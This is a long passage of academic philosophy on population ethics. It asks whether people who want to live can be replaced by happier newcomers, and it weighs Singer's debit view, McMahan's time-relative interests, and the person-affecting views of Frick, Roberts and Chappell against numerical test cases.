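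His next objection is that the debit view leaves no room for positive well-being. People start life with no desires, then acquire conditional ones, and develop categorical desires only as they mature. If each new desire puts their well-being below zero and satisfying it only brings them back to zero, they can never rise above it. On a theory that counts only preferences, the best possible life would be neutral and any life with a permanently frustrated desire would be worse than neutral, so no actual life would be worth living.

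McMahan concludes from this that developing and satisfying a categorical desire must be a positive good for the person who has it. He thinks it should then also be good to create someone who will develop and satisfy such desires. If he is right on both points, the newcomers' satisfied wishes again count in favour of creating them. Considering only wishes, the agent would then choose Replace if there were more than twenty newcomers.

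The claim that new desires are good is more secure for existing people than for people who might be created. A woman who takes up astronomy at fifty and loves it has a better life than she would otherwise have had, but creating a person who will love astronomy doesn't make anyone's life better than it would have been. A defender of Singer can therefore accept that new desires benefit existing people without accepting that there is a reason to create people who will have them.

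Singer could instead say that new interests are valuable because they serve older, broader desires, such as the desire to go on having a good life. McMahan replies that this assumes what it is supposed to explain. On the debit view, a good life could consist only in satisfying the desires a person already has. That person would have no reason to want new desires, since satisfying them would add nothing and she might fail to satisfy them.

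He also quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that being without some of the things one wants is an "indispensable part of happiness". Russell thought that rich people who can satisfy every whim without effort miss something they need. If striving for a goal is good in itself, an unsatisfied desire is more than a debit. This is a bigger problem for the pure debit view than for Singer's combined view, on which the happiness that comes from striving can count as preference-independent value.

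The combined view faces a different difficulty. Suppose a new person will have 60 units of happiness and a few unsatisfied desires that together count for 5 units against her. To avoid antinatalism, Singer has to say that the happiness can outweigh the frustration. But if happiness can outweigh frustrated desires, enough of it should also outweigh a frustrated desire to live.

This can happen with fairly few newcomers. If the test cases had *n* newcomers instead of ten, Replace would be worth 60*n* − 10*w* against 500 for Keep, ignoring minor disappointments. If each wish counts for 100 units, twice the well-being each of the ten stands to lose, Replace wins with 26 newcomers. At 1,000 units per wish, it wins with 176. On the debit view, the newcomers' happiness can therefore justify replacement even though their satisfied wishes cannot.

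Singer could block this by giving preferences lexical priority over preference-independent value. But then no amount of happiness could make up for a new person's unsatisfied desires, and creating her would be wrong. McMahan concludes that the combined view must either allow people to be replaced or imply antinatalism.

If every thwarted wish to live had lexical priority over happiness, it would be wrong to create anyone who would die wanting more life, however happy she had been. This would be so even if happiness could outweigh lesser desires, and it would rule out creating many people, since many die while still wanting to live. A defender could give priority only to wishes that the agent itself thwarts by killing. That would protect the ten, but it would add something like a constraint against killing, and the ten would be protected by that constraint rather than by the debit view.

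Singer had already partly conceded this point in the discussion of his extract at the National Humanities Center. Leslie Francis objected that greater credits elsewhere can outweigh a debt even if nothing cancels it, and Singer agreed. He said he had meant only that creating someone with an equally good life does not make up for killing someone who wants to live. He had not shown that it could never be justifiable to kill one being because another with a much better life would take its place. In Replace, the newcomers would have 60 units each, whereas the ten would have had 50. Singer's concession leaves open how large such a difference has to be.

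### What a defender can still say

A defender who accepts antifrustrationism in full can keep the strongest result in the table, that no number of newcomers ever justifies thwarting the ten wishes. But the defender must then also prefer the lifeless universe, and accept that the ten people's future frustrations might justify killing them anyway. This position is consistent, but it is a strange one to adopt out of concern for people who want to live.

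McMahan suggests a less drastic repair. Singer could drop the debit view and treat satisfied preferences as positively good, but only for people who exist whatever the agent chooses. If only wishes counted, Keep would be worth 10*w* and Replace −10*w*, because the newcomers' satisfied wishes would give the agent no reason to create them. Singer could then add preference-independent value, giving it less weight than preferences, to explain why it is wrong to create miserable people and permissible to create happy ones.

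This version avoids antinatalism and allows existing people to benefit from new desires. It also makes replacement harder to justify. If each wish counts for 100 units, Keep is worth 500 plus 1,000, while Replace is worth 60*n* minus 1,000. Replace is then better only with at least 42 newcomers, up from 26 on the combined view with debits. McMahan thinks this kind of theory would rarely, if ever, permit replacement in practice. But if the theory is purely utilitarian, some number of happy people, or some very large number of happy animals, would still justify killing someone who strongly wants to live. For this reason, McMahan's own view adds constraints against killing.

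One might also soften the debit view for newcomers by letting satisfied preferences cancel frustrated ones within a life, without taking the value of that life above zero. The life of the woman with 999 satisfied desires and one frustrated desire would then count as neutral, while a thoroughly miserable life would still count as bad. The ten would stay protected, and having children would be permissible.

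But the debit view would then lose one of its attractions. In the case of the woman who could wait three months before conceiving, both possible children would have more of their desires satisfied than frustrated, so both would count as zero, and she would no longer have a reason to wait. A defender could reply that she should wait because the second child would be happier, but that happiness is preference-independent value, and enough of it could justify Replace.

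### When other living people want something else

Even on an unmodified debit view, the preferences of other people who already exist could outweigh someone's wish to live. Singer's principle always allowed this, and his answer to Hart excludes only preferences that the agent would have to create. In Remove, the six survivors already exist, and they may want the resources that the four would use.

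Let *r* be the strength of each survivor's preference for the extra resources, and *w* the strength of each wish to live. On the debit view, Keep frustrates six of these preferences, for a total debit of 6*r*, and Remove thwarts four wishes to live, for a total debit of 4*w*. Remove is better if *r* is more than two-thirds of *w*. Few people want extra resources nearly as much as they want to live, so Keep will usually be better in a group of ten. But if 600 people would benefit from the same four deaths, Remove would be better whenever *r* is more than 1/150 of *w*.

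Zuolo makes the general objection that Singer's theory cannot rule out cases where someone's stronger preferences can be satisfied only by killing another self-conscious being. R. G. Frey reaches a similar conclusion without supposing that anyone would gain resources. In his comment on the extract, he imagines millions of people who intensely want one person dead. If their desires add up, together they can outweigh the victim's desire to live. Frey thinks preference utilitarians need a principle that gives a person's desires about their own future more weight than other people's desires about it.

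Singer replies that, at the most fundamental level, every desire must be counted, including a sadist's desire to torture. He argues that victims suffer far more from torture than sadists do from being denied it, so societies are right to ban torture, encourage revulsion towards it and give sadistic desires no weight in everyday decisions. This may deal with a single sadist, but Frey's case involves millions of people whose desires all favour the same outcome. The idealised agent also decides at Singer's fundamental level, where those desires still count.

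Singer counts only the desires people would have if they were fully informed and thinking calmly. That might exclude much of the hatred in Frey's example, especially if it came from false beliefs about the victim. It would help the four people in Remove less, because the six survivors need not hate them or believe anything false about them. The survivors may simply want food, space or medicine that the four would otherwise use, and learning exactly how much better their own lives would be might strengthen that desire.

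## The view that existing people have claims that possible people lack

On the debit view, satisfied wishes add no value. This protects the ten from replacement, but it also counts against every new life. Another way to protect the ten is to accept that happiness and satisfied wishes are good, but to count them only for certain people. The ten already exist, so the agent can owe them something. If it never creates the newcomers, it has deprived nobody of 60 units.

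Narveson's slogan about making people happy, but not making happy people, expresses this view. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* gives a practical example before arguing against the view. A donor could give $4,500 to the Against Malaria Foundation and save a child, who would live another 70 good years. Giving it to the Nuclear Threat Initiative instead would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by only one in ten quadrillion. But if humanity survives, the future might contain a hundred quadrillion good lives, so the expected gain is ten lives, or 700 years. A donor who prefers the malaria charity can reply that the child exists now, while nearly all the people who would live those 700 years need never exist.

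### Reasons that depend on existence

Johann Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, tries to explain why this difference matters. On the total view, he argues, people matter because their well-being makes the world better. He thinks instead that well-being matters because people matter, and that a person matters because of features she has, such as the ability to choose her own ends. Someone who doesn't exist in an outcome has no features in it, so her missing happiness is no cause for moral concern there. If the agent had a reason to create her, ignoring that reason would be a cause for concern.

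On this view, reasons to benefit someone depend on her existing. Frick compares them to reasons to keep a promise, which a person has only after making one. He also gives the example of someone considering climbing Everest, who has a reason not to go if she lacks an oxygen mask but doesn't gain a reason to go by owning one.

According to Frick, the agent has a reason to ensure that, if it creates someone, her life is worth living. It can comply by giving her a good life or by not creating her. If a good life is impossible for her, it can comply only by not creating her, so it has a reason not to create her. If she already exists and nothing can change that, it has a reason to make her life worth living. Frick adds a reason to prefer the happier of two lives for the same person. Since the ten already exist, the agent has a reason to give them their 50 units each, but it has no such reason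 to create the newcomers and give them 60.

The published version of the argument, Frick's *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), has several critics. *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons to bring about good states of affairs with reasons that concern particular people. Aaron (2022) denies both that promising is a good parallel and that Frick's conclusion follows from the assumption that we should benefit people for their own sake. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, also criticise the account, though they find it more plausible than earlier ones.

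Someone might resist the argument by adopting McMahan's position that creating someone with a good life benefits her, even though never existing would not have been worse for her. An agent could then create a happy newcomer for her own sake, since in the outcome where she exists, she has all the features that make people matter. The good she would have could be a reason to create her even though, as Frick rightly says, nobody suffers a loss if the agent leaves her out. Frick acknowledges that he has no decisive argument against people who think a new happy life is a gain.

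### Whose well-being counts

Other theories count only some people's well-being. Presentism counts only people who exist when the agent makes its choice. Necessitarianism counts only necessary people, who exist at some time whichever option the agent chooses. In the test cases, both groups are the original ten people, so the future well-being that counts is 500 units in Keep, zero in Replace and 540 in Remove.

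Both theories reject Replace, even if the newcomers would have 60 million units each. But they rank Remove above Keep, because the survivors gain more than the other four lose, and all ten belong to the group whose interests count.

Even the protection that presentism gives existing people against newcomers ends once the newcomers exist. Suppose someone else has already created them, and only one of the two groups can go on living. All twenty people now count, and the newcomers' 600 is more than the original ten's 500, so presentism implies that the agent should end the lives of the original ten.

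Actualism counts everyone who ever exists in the actual world, including people who exist because of the agent's choice. Suppose Keep and Replace are the only options. If the agent chooses Keep, only the original ten count, and Keep is better because it gives them 500 units while Replace gives them none. If the agent chooses Replace, all twenty count, and Replace is better because it gives the newcomers 600 units while Keep gives the original ten 500. The second result assumes that existing can benefit the newcomers. If it cannot, the choice makes only the original ten better or worse off, and Keep is better for them.

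Frick objects that the rightness of an act should not depend on whether someone performs it. The agent would have to know whether it will choose Replace before it could find out whether it should. Even an idealised agent that could predict its own choice would get no help, because whichever of the two options it predicted would turn out to be best.

Frick also describes a case in which an actualist cannot avoid acting wrongly. An agent has to create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. For an actualist, only the interests of the person the agent creates count, so whichever one it creates, it should have created the other. The sensible answer is to create J, who would suffer less.

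This problem affects strong actualism, on which every option is judged by the interests of whoever turns out to be actual. On weak actualism, an option is permissible if no alternative is better for the people who exist in that option. An agent can apply this test without knowing which option it will choose. But both Keep and Replace pass the test, since each is best for the people who exist in it.

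### Roberts on losses

The philosopher Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, distinguishes between losses rather than between people. She thinks that everyone matters, including people who never exist, but that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome at some time. Roberts used to call this view variabilism and now calls it the loss distinction thesis.

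If Keep and Replace are the only options, nobody who exists in Keep loses anything. Each newcomer misses out on 60 units, but she never exists in Keep, so her loss doesn't count against it. In Replace, each of the ten loses 50 units.

The losses change when Remove is available, because the six survivors could then have had 90 units each. Under Keep, they lose 40 units each, or 240 in all. Under Replace, they lose 90 each and the other four people lose 50 each, or 740 in all. Under Remove, the six lose nothing and the other four lose 50 each, or 200 in all. An agent that tries to minimise the total loss therefore chooses Remove.

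The loss distinction thesis doesn't require the agent to add up losses in this way. Roberts suggests comparing outcomes person by person, so that one outcome is worse than another if it is worse for somebody and better for nobody. This principle leaves Keep and Remove unranked, since each is worse than the other for somebody.

Roberts rejects the idea that enough people who never exist could outweigh one existing individual's loss. She imagines leaving a bobcat kitten to suffer and creating twenty happy kittens to make up for it. She doesn't think creating them would make it permissible to leave the first kitten to suffer, and she doubts that creating thirty or forty would help.

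Frick complains that Roberts's view seems tailored to produce the answers she wants. If a loss counts whenever the person who suffers it exists, it is unclear why a gain should not count in the same way. Roberts replies that the distinction is not arbitrary, since people needn't have children but should make things better rather than worse for any children they do have. This reply restates the intuition more than it explains it, but her view only has to be credible for her argument to work, because she is trying to show that McMahan cannot assume it is false without argument.

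### Views that permit replacement

*Repugnance and replacement*, a post that compares theories of this kind, concludes that many of them would allow killing people and replacing them with others who are much better off. The post describes the philosopher Teruji Thomas's view, on which one outcome is better than another only if it contains more well-being and does less harm to the people in it. Replace contains more well-being than Keep but does more harm, so neither is better and the agent may choose either. Remove is better than Keep on both counts.

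The post leans towards a view based on that of the economist Partha Dasgupta. On this view, the agent first discards any outcome that is worse than another with the same number of people, and then chooses whichever remaining outcome is best for necessary people. Ten people ever live in Keep and ten in Remove, and Remove has the higher total, so the agent discards Keep. It then chooses Remove over Replace because Remove is better for the original ten.

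The table assumes that existing can benefit the newcomers and that the agent adds up well-being or losses across people.

| View | Choice between Keep and Replace | Choice among all three |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism and necessitarianism | Keep | Remove |
| Strong actualism | Whichever the agent chooses | Replace or Remove, whichever the agent chooses |
| Weak actualism | Either | Replace or Remove |
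| Roberts's view | Keep | Remove |
| Thomas's view | Either | Replace or Remove |
| Dasgupta's view | Keep | Remove |

Once Remove is available, these theories all forbid Keep, the only option that grants all ten wishes. They do so because they let gains to some existing people outweigh losses to others. On presentism, Keep would rank above Remove if each thwarted wish to live counted for more than 10 units.

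Thornley draws a related distinction between hard and soft views. Hard views forbid creating happy people if this makes existing people worse off, while soft views permit it if the new lives are good enough. A soft view can therefore permit Replace, which hard views forbid. But hard views can be implausibly strict about small sacrifices. Suppose future generations will exist only if someone endures the slight pain of scratching her finger. A hard view forbids her to scratch it, however many wonderful lives would follow.

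### Counting preferences instead of people

These figures leave out the wish to go on existing. Presentism gives the ten the same protection from Replace whether they long to live or hardly care, as long as they would have 50 more units. Preference-affecting views take the wish into account by treating preferences as the other theories treat people. They favour satisfying the preferences people have, but are neutral about creating and satisfying new ones. Unlike the debit view, they can treat a satisfied preference as a positive good if the preference exists whatever the agent does.

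Counting people differs from counting preferences even within a single life. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove all these desires, leave him wanting only things like casual sex, mindless work and television, and make his life more satisfying overall.

Arneson exists whether or not he takes the pill, so if well-being consists of satisfaction, necessitarianism about people implies that taking it would be better for him. Necessitarianism about preferences implies the opposite. He already loves Sam and philosophy, whatever he decides, but he will have the new desires only if he takes the pill, so satisfying them cannot make up for what he would give up.

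The same reasoning protects the ten. Each of them already wishes to go on existing, so that wish counts whichever option the agent chooses. The newcomers' wishes exist only in Replace, and satisfying them gives the agent no reason to choose it, however many newcomers there are. In Remove, though, the survivors' existing desires could still outweigh the four people's wish to live, as they could on the debit view.

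On a strict version of this view, the prospect of satisfying desires that the ten will form only if they live cannot count in favour of Keep. Most of the desires they would have in later life are of this kind, so nearly all of their protection has to come from what they want now. This is awkward, because a newborn baby or someone too depressed to want anything would have very little protection. A defender could reply that such people already have dispositions to enjoy things, and that these should count as preferences. This stretches the meaning of "preference", but it still distinguishes them from possible newcomers, who have no dispositions.

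Actualist versions give existing people less protection. Suppose Bob wants to go on living, but he could die and be replaced by a new person, Sally. If Bob lives, only his preferences count, and they favour his survival. If Sally replaces him, her preferences count as well, and if she gains more than he loses, their combined preferences favour the replacement. Each outcome is then best by the preferences of the people in it, so a weak actualist may choose either.

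One could also combine preference-affecting reasons with a concern for total well-being, so that only a large gain would justify replacement. McMahan suggests a similar repair to Singer's theory.

### When the new people would be miserable

Ignoring possible people seems much less reasonable when their lives would be terrible. Thornley imagines that Nikita makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If only existing or necessary people count, she acts wrongly, because the only people who matter end up worse off.

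A common repair is to count misery wherever it occurs but happiness only among necessary people. This does not change the results in the test cases, because nobody in them has negative well-being. However, treating happiness and misery differently needs an explanation. Frick's conditional reasons offer one, because an agent that cannot give someone a life worth living can comply with them only by not creating her. Roberts can say that a miserable person's loss counts because she exists in the outcome where she suffers it.

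Nebel argues in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* that existing can be worse for someone than not existing, even though it cannot be better. He builds his account on a similar asymmetry about early death. Bader uses a person-affecting view for one half of the problem in *The asymmetry*, and a requirement of structural consistency for the other.

Counting misery but not happiness creates a new difficulty. Roberts discusses a case in which McMahan imagines settling a distant planet with a great many people. Most would have good lives, but far fewer would have bad ones. If only the bad lives count, settling the planet seems wrong however many people would be happy there.

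Roberts replies that settling the planet can be permissible because each possible settler has a much better chance of a good life than of a bad one. She compares this to a parent's choice for a child whose life would otherwise be worth nothing to the child. The parent may choose something that will very probably make that life much better but might make it worse than nothing. The gamble is acceptable for each settler, so the happiness of some doesn't have to make up for the misery of others. Roberts still thinks that a world with the miserable settlers is worse than one in which nobody settles the planet.

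Her reply works well for ordinary people, who cannot tell which settlers will be miserable. The idealised agent would know, so it could not describe the miserable settlers' lives as a good gamble for them. It would need some other reason to settle the planet.

### Different people in different futures

The case of the woman who could have a healthier child by waiting three months to conceive is an example of Parfit's non-identity problem. If she doesn't wait, the child she has cannot complain of being worse off than if she had waited, since that child would then never have existed.

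Neither child exists when the woman decides, and whether either will ever exist depends on her choice. Presentism and necessitarianism therefore give her no reason to wait for the child's sake. If she doesn't wait, the healthier child never exists, so actualism doesn't condemn her either. Frick makes the same objection to Roberts's view, since the healthier child's loss occurs in an outcome where that child does not exist.

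The same problem arises for large policies. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* describes a carbon policy that would make life slightly worse for the 8 billion people alive now but much better for trillions of people living two or more centuries from now. The policy would also change when people conceive children, so those trillions would be different people from the ones who would otherwise have existed. If only the people alive now count, the policy does a little harm and no good.

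Some defenders respond with what Thornley calls wide views, which match up people in different outcomes even when they are not the same person. On these views, the two possible children count as counterparts, so the woman should wait, just as she should choose the better life for a single child.

But wide views can favour replacement when new people will exist in either case. Suppose Keep would also lead to a later generation of 100 people with 50 units each, while Replace would lead to a different 100 people with 60 units each. The original ten lose 500 units in Replace, but matching each later person in Keep with one in Replace gives a total gain of 1,000 units.

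*Repugnance and replacement* gives a much larger example, in which someone kills 8 billion humans early and replaces a trillion future humans with artificial minds that are ten times better off. It suggests that wide views should usually favour the replacement, unless they give priority to humanity or to the worse off.

Frick tries to solve the problem without matching people up. He thinks that if the woman is going to create a child, she has a reason to create the happier one. This doesn't give her a reason to create the happier child rather than nobody. Similarly, someone who is going to make a promise to one of two people has a reason to choose the person to whom she could keep it fully, but she needn't have a reason to make either promise.

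Since the agent creates nobody in Keep, this principle gives it no reason to choose Replace. So Frick's solution protects the ten better than a wide view does. But he has to give up the idea that a choice can be wrong only if it is worse for someone. If the woman doesn't wait, she fails to follow her reason even though nobody is worse off.

### The fission argument

Thornley argues that person-affecting views lose much of their appeal when one person can split into two. Suppose surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into a copy of her body. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both have her memories and personality and continue her stream of consciousness. If Anna doesn't split, she has a life worth 80 units and then dies. If she splits, her life before the split is worth 70 units, and Lefty's and Righty's lives are worth 100 each.

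If Lefty and Righty count as new people whose well-being gives no reason to create them, Anna should not split, because she would lose 10 units. But this seems wrong even if only Anna's interests matter. If only Lefty survived the operation, we would naturally say that Anna had gained the extra life. As Parfit argued, it doesn't seem any worse for her if Righty survives too.

Giving Lefty and Righty half weight each doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Anna could either live an undivided life of 80 units or have 10 units before splitting, with Lefty and Righty having 60 each afterwards. Under half weights, splitting comes to 70, so she should choose the undivided life.

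Thornley compares this with an intermediate case where Anna again has 10 units before splitting, but Lefty has 90 afterwards and Righty has 10. Anna and Lefty alone have 100 units, so this seems better for Anna than the undivided life. Giving Lefty and Righty 60 each seems better still, because the total well-being is greater and more equally shared. Splitting therefore seems better for Anna than not splitting, but half weights imply the opposite.

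The remaining option is to count Lefty and Righty fully, as if they were continuations of an existing person. But anyone who then adds up well-being faces the same kind of problem as the total view. If the agent could split each of the ten people into 100, each with only one unit of well-being, the total would be 1,000, twice the total in Keep, though each life would be barely worth living.

Thornley gives a riskier example in which people reproduce by splitting. On Thornley's figures, a view that counts their successors fully could require everyone now alive to give up a wonderful life for one barely worth living, to gain an eight-in-ten-million chance of a long future.

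A defender can reply that these sacrifices would benefit the people who make them, since their lives would continue in the people who result from the splits. Thornley takes little comfort from this, but admits to having no further argument about the risky case. The reply is more convincing for people who want such a future than for people who would hate to split, but none of the views that count only well-being distinguishes between these two groups.

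The argument doesn't give the agent a reason to choose Replace. The newcomers have no connection to the ten, so the ten cannot regard the newcomers' lives as continuations of their own. The argument mainly affects people who adopt a person-affecting view to avoid the total view's conclusions about huge populations. Someone who adopts a person-affecting view because the ten have something to lose still has that reason to hold it.

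### Whether ethics has to rank every outcome

Some objections to these theories assume that an agent should be able to rank any two possible populations. Broome's case against neutrality, for instance, depends on comparing the goodness of whole outcomes. A defender may question this assumption because much of ethics concerns how to respond to people's interests, and in population ethics it is not settled whose interests there will be.

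On this more modest approach, ethics would still limit how people create others. It might be wrong to create someone who will regret existing, or to give a new person a worse life than one easily could have. But ethics would not need a principle that determines how many people there should be. Many people take a similar view of having children. They think that parents have strong duties to their children, but that people are free not to have any.

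A commenter on *Repugnance and replacement* proposes a test on which one world is better than another only if changing from the first to the second would be bad and changing back would be good. If changing from Keep to Replace meant killing the ten, and changing back meant killing the newcomers, both changes might be bad, and then neither world would be better. The test concerns what it would be right to do to the people who already exist, so its result can depend on who they are.

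Ralf Bader's same-number utilitarianism, as Thornley describes it, also leaves some outcomes unranked, because it ranks populations by their total well-being only when they are the same size. If it counts everyone who ever lives, Remove is better than Keep, while Replace is neither better nor worse than either.

If Keep and Replace are unranked, the agent cannot justify killing the ten by claiming that this would make the world better, but it also cannot reject Replace for making the world worse. To rule out Replace, a defender has to say that the agent owes the ten something it doesn't owe the newcomers, such as not ending their lives against their will.

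## How much weight the wish to live should carry

An agent can owe the ten something extra without treating the newcomers' happiness as worthless. A middle position gives it some reason to create happy people and a stronger reason to give the same amount of well-being to people who already exist. McMahan and the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell both hold views of this kind. Chappell thinks saving a child from malaria clearly matters more than paying for a fertility treatment that leads to one more child, although the new child's happy life would be good too. It is harder to say how much stronger the reason to benefit existing people is, and whether any extra strength is enough to protect the ten.

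### Why the same benefit might count for less

McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, compares three ways of adding 20 years of good life to the world. An agent could ensure that a child who will live to 80 is born instead of a different child who would live to 60. It could enable someone who will be born in any case to live to 80 instead of 60. Or it could do the same for someone alive today.

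Creating the longer-lived child seems as good as helping the future person. Helping the future person seems as good as helping the living one, since when someone is born seems to matter no more than how far away she lives. It should follow that creating the longer-lived child is as good as helping the living person. Yet McMahan suspects many people would think the agent ought to help the living person.

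These judgements cannot all be right, and he suggests giving up the comparison between the child and the future person. If the agent creates the longer-lived child, the future person dies at 60 and can truthfully say that he could have had 20 more years without making anyone worse off. If the agent helps him instead, the child who is born will live only to 60, but she has no complaint, because she would otherwise never have existed. A benefit may therefore matter less if its recipient would not otherwise have existed.

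An argument from complaints could easily seem to show that an agent has no reason to create happy people, since people who never exist cannot complain. But McMahan thinks the happiness they would have gives an agent some reason to create them. Most people agree that it is better to create a child who will live to 80 than one who will live to 60. McMahan finds it odd that a good life should count when the alternative is a shorter life for someone else, but not when the alternative is nobody. Jonathan Glover observed that a policy of picking the best apples doesn't give anyone a reason to pick as many as possible. McMahan answers that someone with no reason to pick apples would have no reason to pick better ones. Frick's comparison with choosing between two promises suggests a way to resist McMahan's answer.

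An agent that discounts newcomers' happiness can wrongly conclude that a good life would be bad. Suppose a new life would contain 70 units of good and 10 units of bad. If the agent cuts only the good to a tenth, it compares 7 with 10 and judges the life bad, even though the person living it would be well off. McMahan distinguishes a benefit's reason-giving weight (its strength as a reason to create someone) from its cancelling weight (its power to make up for harms in the same life). He would avoid the mistake by discounting only the reason-giving weight. The life then has 60 units of net good for the person who lives it, even if the agent's reason to create her is only as strong as its reason to give an existing person 6 units.

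The antinatalist philosopher David Benatar denies that the good in a new life can cancel the harm. McMahan tests this claim by imagining two couples and only enough birth control for one. One couple's child would live for about two years in unrelenting pain. The other couple's child would live happily for more than 80 years, but ordinary pains over that time would add up to slightly more suffering. If good cancels no harm, the birth control should go to the couple who would have the happy child. This implausible result is a strong reason to give new people's happiness full cancelling weight, which also lets the middle position avoid the debit view's conclusion that nearly every new life is a loss.

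### Time-relative interests

McMahan also has an account of how much an existing person has at stake in her own future. On this account, how strong her present interest in a future good is depends on how good it will be when it comes and on how strongly her present self is psychologically connected to the self who will enjoy it. Memories, lasting beliefs, character traits and plans all provide such connections. Her interests are time-relative because the connections are stronger between some times than others.

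The simplest way to combine the two factors is to multiply them. Suppose a newborn baby has 90 units of well-being ahead and a connection to that future of 0.05, on a scale from zero to one. The baby's present interest in living is then 4.5 units. An adult with 50 units ahead and a connection of 0.8 has an interest of 40. The adult therefore has the stronger interest, although the baby would lose more by dying.

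If only the size of the loss mattered, the worst time to die would be right after beginning to exist. Few people believe this. McMahan points out that around two-thirds of naturally conceived embryos die in the first few months of pregnancy, and that no scientifically advanced society has made more than a slight effort to save them. His account explains the lack of concern, since an embryo has almost no psychological connection to the person it might become. But people who don't regard embryos as persons can explain it more simply, because on their view no person has died.

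The account does not by itself make the future of the ten worth more than 50 units each, because a discount can only reduce that figure. Their protection comes from McMahan's further claim that reasons based on interests are stronger than impersonal reasons to produce the same benefits by creating someone. If reasons based on interests were four times as strong, for example, ten interests of 40 units would count for as much as 1,600 units of newcomers' well-being, and Keep would win until there were 27 newcomers.

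The discount matters greatly for very long lives. Suppose a person's connection to her future halves every hundred years, and each future year would give her one unit of well-being. Even if she would live for ever, her present interest in that future is at most about 144 units. The later centuries would still have impersonal value, but they would give the agent hardly more reason to keep her alive than to create a new person who would live through them. McMahan's account therefore protects someone's next few decades much better than her next few millennia, however much she wants both.

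An interest in living is also different from a wish to live. Someone in temporary despair may have a strong interest in living without wanting to. If two of the ten have equally good futures and equally strong connections to them, they have equal interests, even if one longs to live and the other only mildly wants to. Wanting something does have some effect on a person's interest, because forming a plan and later fulfilling it connects her with her future. But an agent that wants to honour the wish itself still has to give it separate weight.

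### Person-directed and undirected reasons

Chappell divides an agent's reasons differently, into person-directed reasons, which come from concern for a particular individual, and undirected reasons, which come from the value of there being more well-being, whoever has it. An agent has both kinds of reason to help someone who exists or will exist whatever it does, but only undirected reasons to create someone. Creating a happy person is therefore good, but the agent wrongs nobody by not creating her.

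Let *C* be the share of a benefit's value that is undirected. On the total view *C* is 1, and on a strict person-affecting view it is 0. Chappell says he would be most comfortable with around 0.5, but could easily be persuaded of any figure from about 0.2 to 0.8.

In the test cases, the ten would have 500 units, which count in full, while the newcomers' 600 units count as 600*C*. Keep therefore beats Replace if *C* is below five-sixths. Every value in Chappell's range is below that, so Keep wins even if the wish to live has no weight of its own. But Remove still beats Keep whatever the value of *C*, as it did on presentism.

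One critic of Chappell thinks *C* should be close to 1. The critic imagines a woman who wants a baby. In one case, someone uses an instant artificial womb to create an infant for her. In the other, she has just given birth, and someone saves her infant from a painless death. The results for mother and child are the same, and the critic has little preference between them. Chappell agrees that, looking back, there may be just as much reason to be thankful for the child's creation as for its rescue. But he thinks the agent should decide from its position beforehand, when only the infant who needs saving exists. On McMahan's account, a newborn also has only a weak interest in its future, so the critic's case may show little about the ten, who are adults with plans.

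### The problem of numbers

If the agent also counts each thwarted wish as a loss of *w* units, the comparison between Keep and *n* newcomers is the same as on Singer's combined view, and Keep wins when

10*w* > 60*n* − 500

If the agent discounts the newcomers' happiness as Chappell suggests, 60*n* becomes 60*Cn*. The table gives the smallest number of newcomers that puts Replace ahead.

| Cost of each thwarted wish | *C* = 1 | *C* = 0.5 | *C* = 0.2 |
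|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 17 | 42 |
| 10 | 11 | 21 | 51 |
| 40 | 16 | 31 | 76 |
| 100 | 26 | 51 | 126 |
| 1,000 | 176 | 351 | 876 |

Raising *w* or lowering *C* moves the threshold but does not remove it. Even if each wish counted for a million units, 166,676 newcomers would be enough at *C* = 1. So enough newcomers can outweigh any finite weight, provided each adds as much as the one before. An agent could instead hold that further happy lives add less and less, so that their total value never passes a certain limit. But if the limit were low enough to protect the ten, the agent would see almost no difference in value between a future with a thousand happy people and one with a trillion.

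The number of survivors also matters in the choice between Keep and Remove, where a *w* above 10 was enough to protect the four. If each survivor gains 40 units from the resources of the four who die, Remove wins when the survivors' total gain is more than 200 + 4*w*. With *w* at 100, it takes at least 16 survivors for Remove to win, instead of six.

McMahan acknowledges that the problem affects his own view and shows that it can arise with only one newcomer. Suppose an agent can either save someone who would live for two more years or create someone who will live for 80. The agent will judge it better to create the newcomer unless it counts a newcomer's years at less than a fortieth of an existing person's.

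A discount this heavy has implausible results in other cases. McMahan imagines a choice between giving a future person five extra years and ensuring that a child who will live to 80 is born instead of a different child who would live to 40. He finds it hard to accept that the five years could matter more. If he is right, each of the child's 40 additional years must count for at least an eighth as much as a year added to a future person's life. McMahan mentions that the discount could be heavier when the alternative to a new person is nobody. That would make the two judgements consistent, but enough new people could still outweigh any existing person.

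There may also be a limit to how large *w* can be. Chappell suggests that death is to some extent bad in itself, beyond the good years it prevents, because it thwarts a person's plans and projects. But he doesn't think that dying in one's teens, however tragic, could make it better never to have lived. If he is right, the intrinsic harm of a painless death must be smaller than the good in the life it ends. Each of the ten has had 40 units, so if *w* were 100 and counted as a harm within her life, an early death would bring her total to −60. With *w* at 40, the highest figure that avoids a negative total, 16 newcomers are enough for Replace to win.

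It is also unclear whose wishes should count. The ten may still want to live when they die in Keep, and so may the newcomers in Replace. If every such death subtracts *w* from an option's value, the ten wishes count against both options, and each newcomer adds 60 − *w*. If *w* is 60 or more, no number of newcomers can justify Replace. But then creating a happy newcomer is not good even when nobody has to make room for her, and if *w* is above 60, it is bad. Lexical priority is the extreme case, which is why McMahan thinks it leads to antinatalism.

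A defender can avoid both difficulties by treating *w* as the strength of a person's objection to being killed. That objection need not make her life go badly. This makes the wish work more like a constraint, as the similar restriction on lexical priority does.

### A constraint against killing

McMahan rejects every form of utilitarianism, partly because of the problem of numbers. He thinks the best way to deny that people are replaceable is to accept a constraint against harming or killing individuals who have not made themselves liable to it, as an attacker might. The constraint's strength depends on the victim's psychological capacities, so it protects a person more than it protects a fish. He does not think the constraint is absolute, so replacing a person could in principle be permissible in extreme conditions, but he thinks it is perhaps enough that doing so is never permissible in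 practice.

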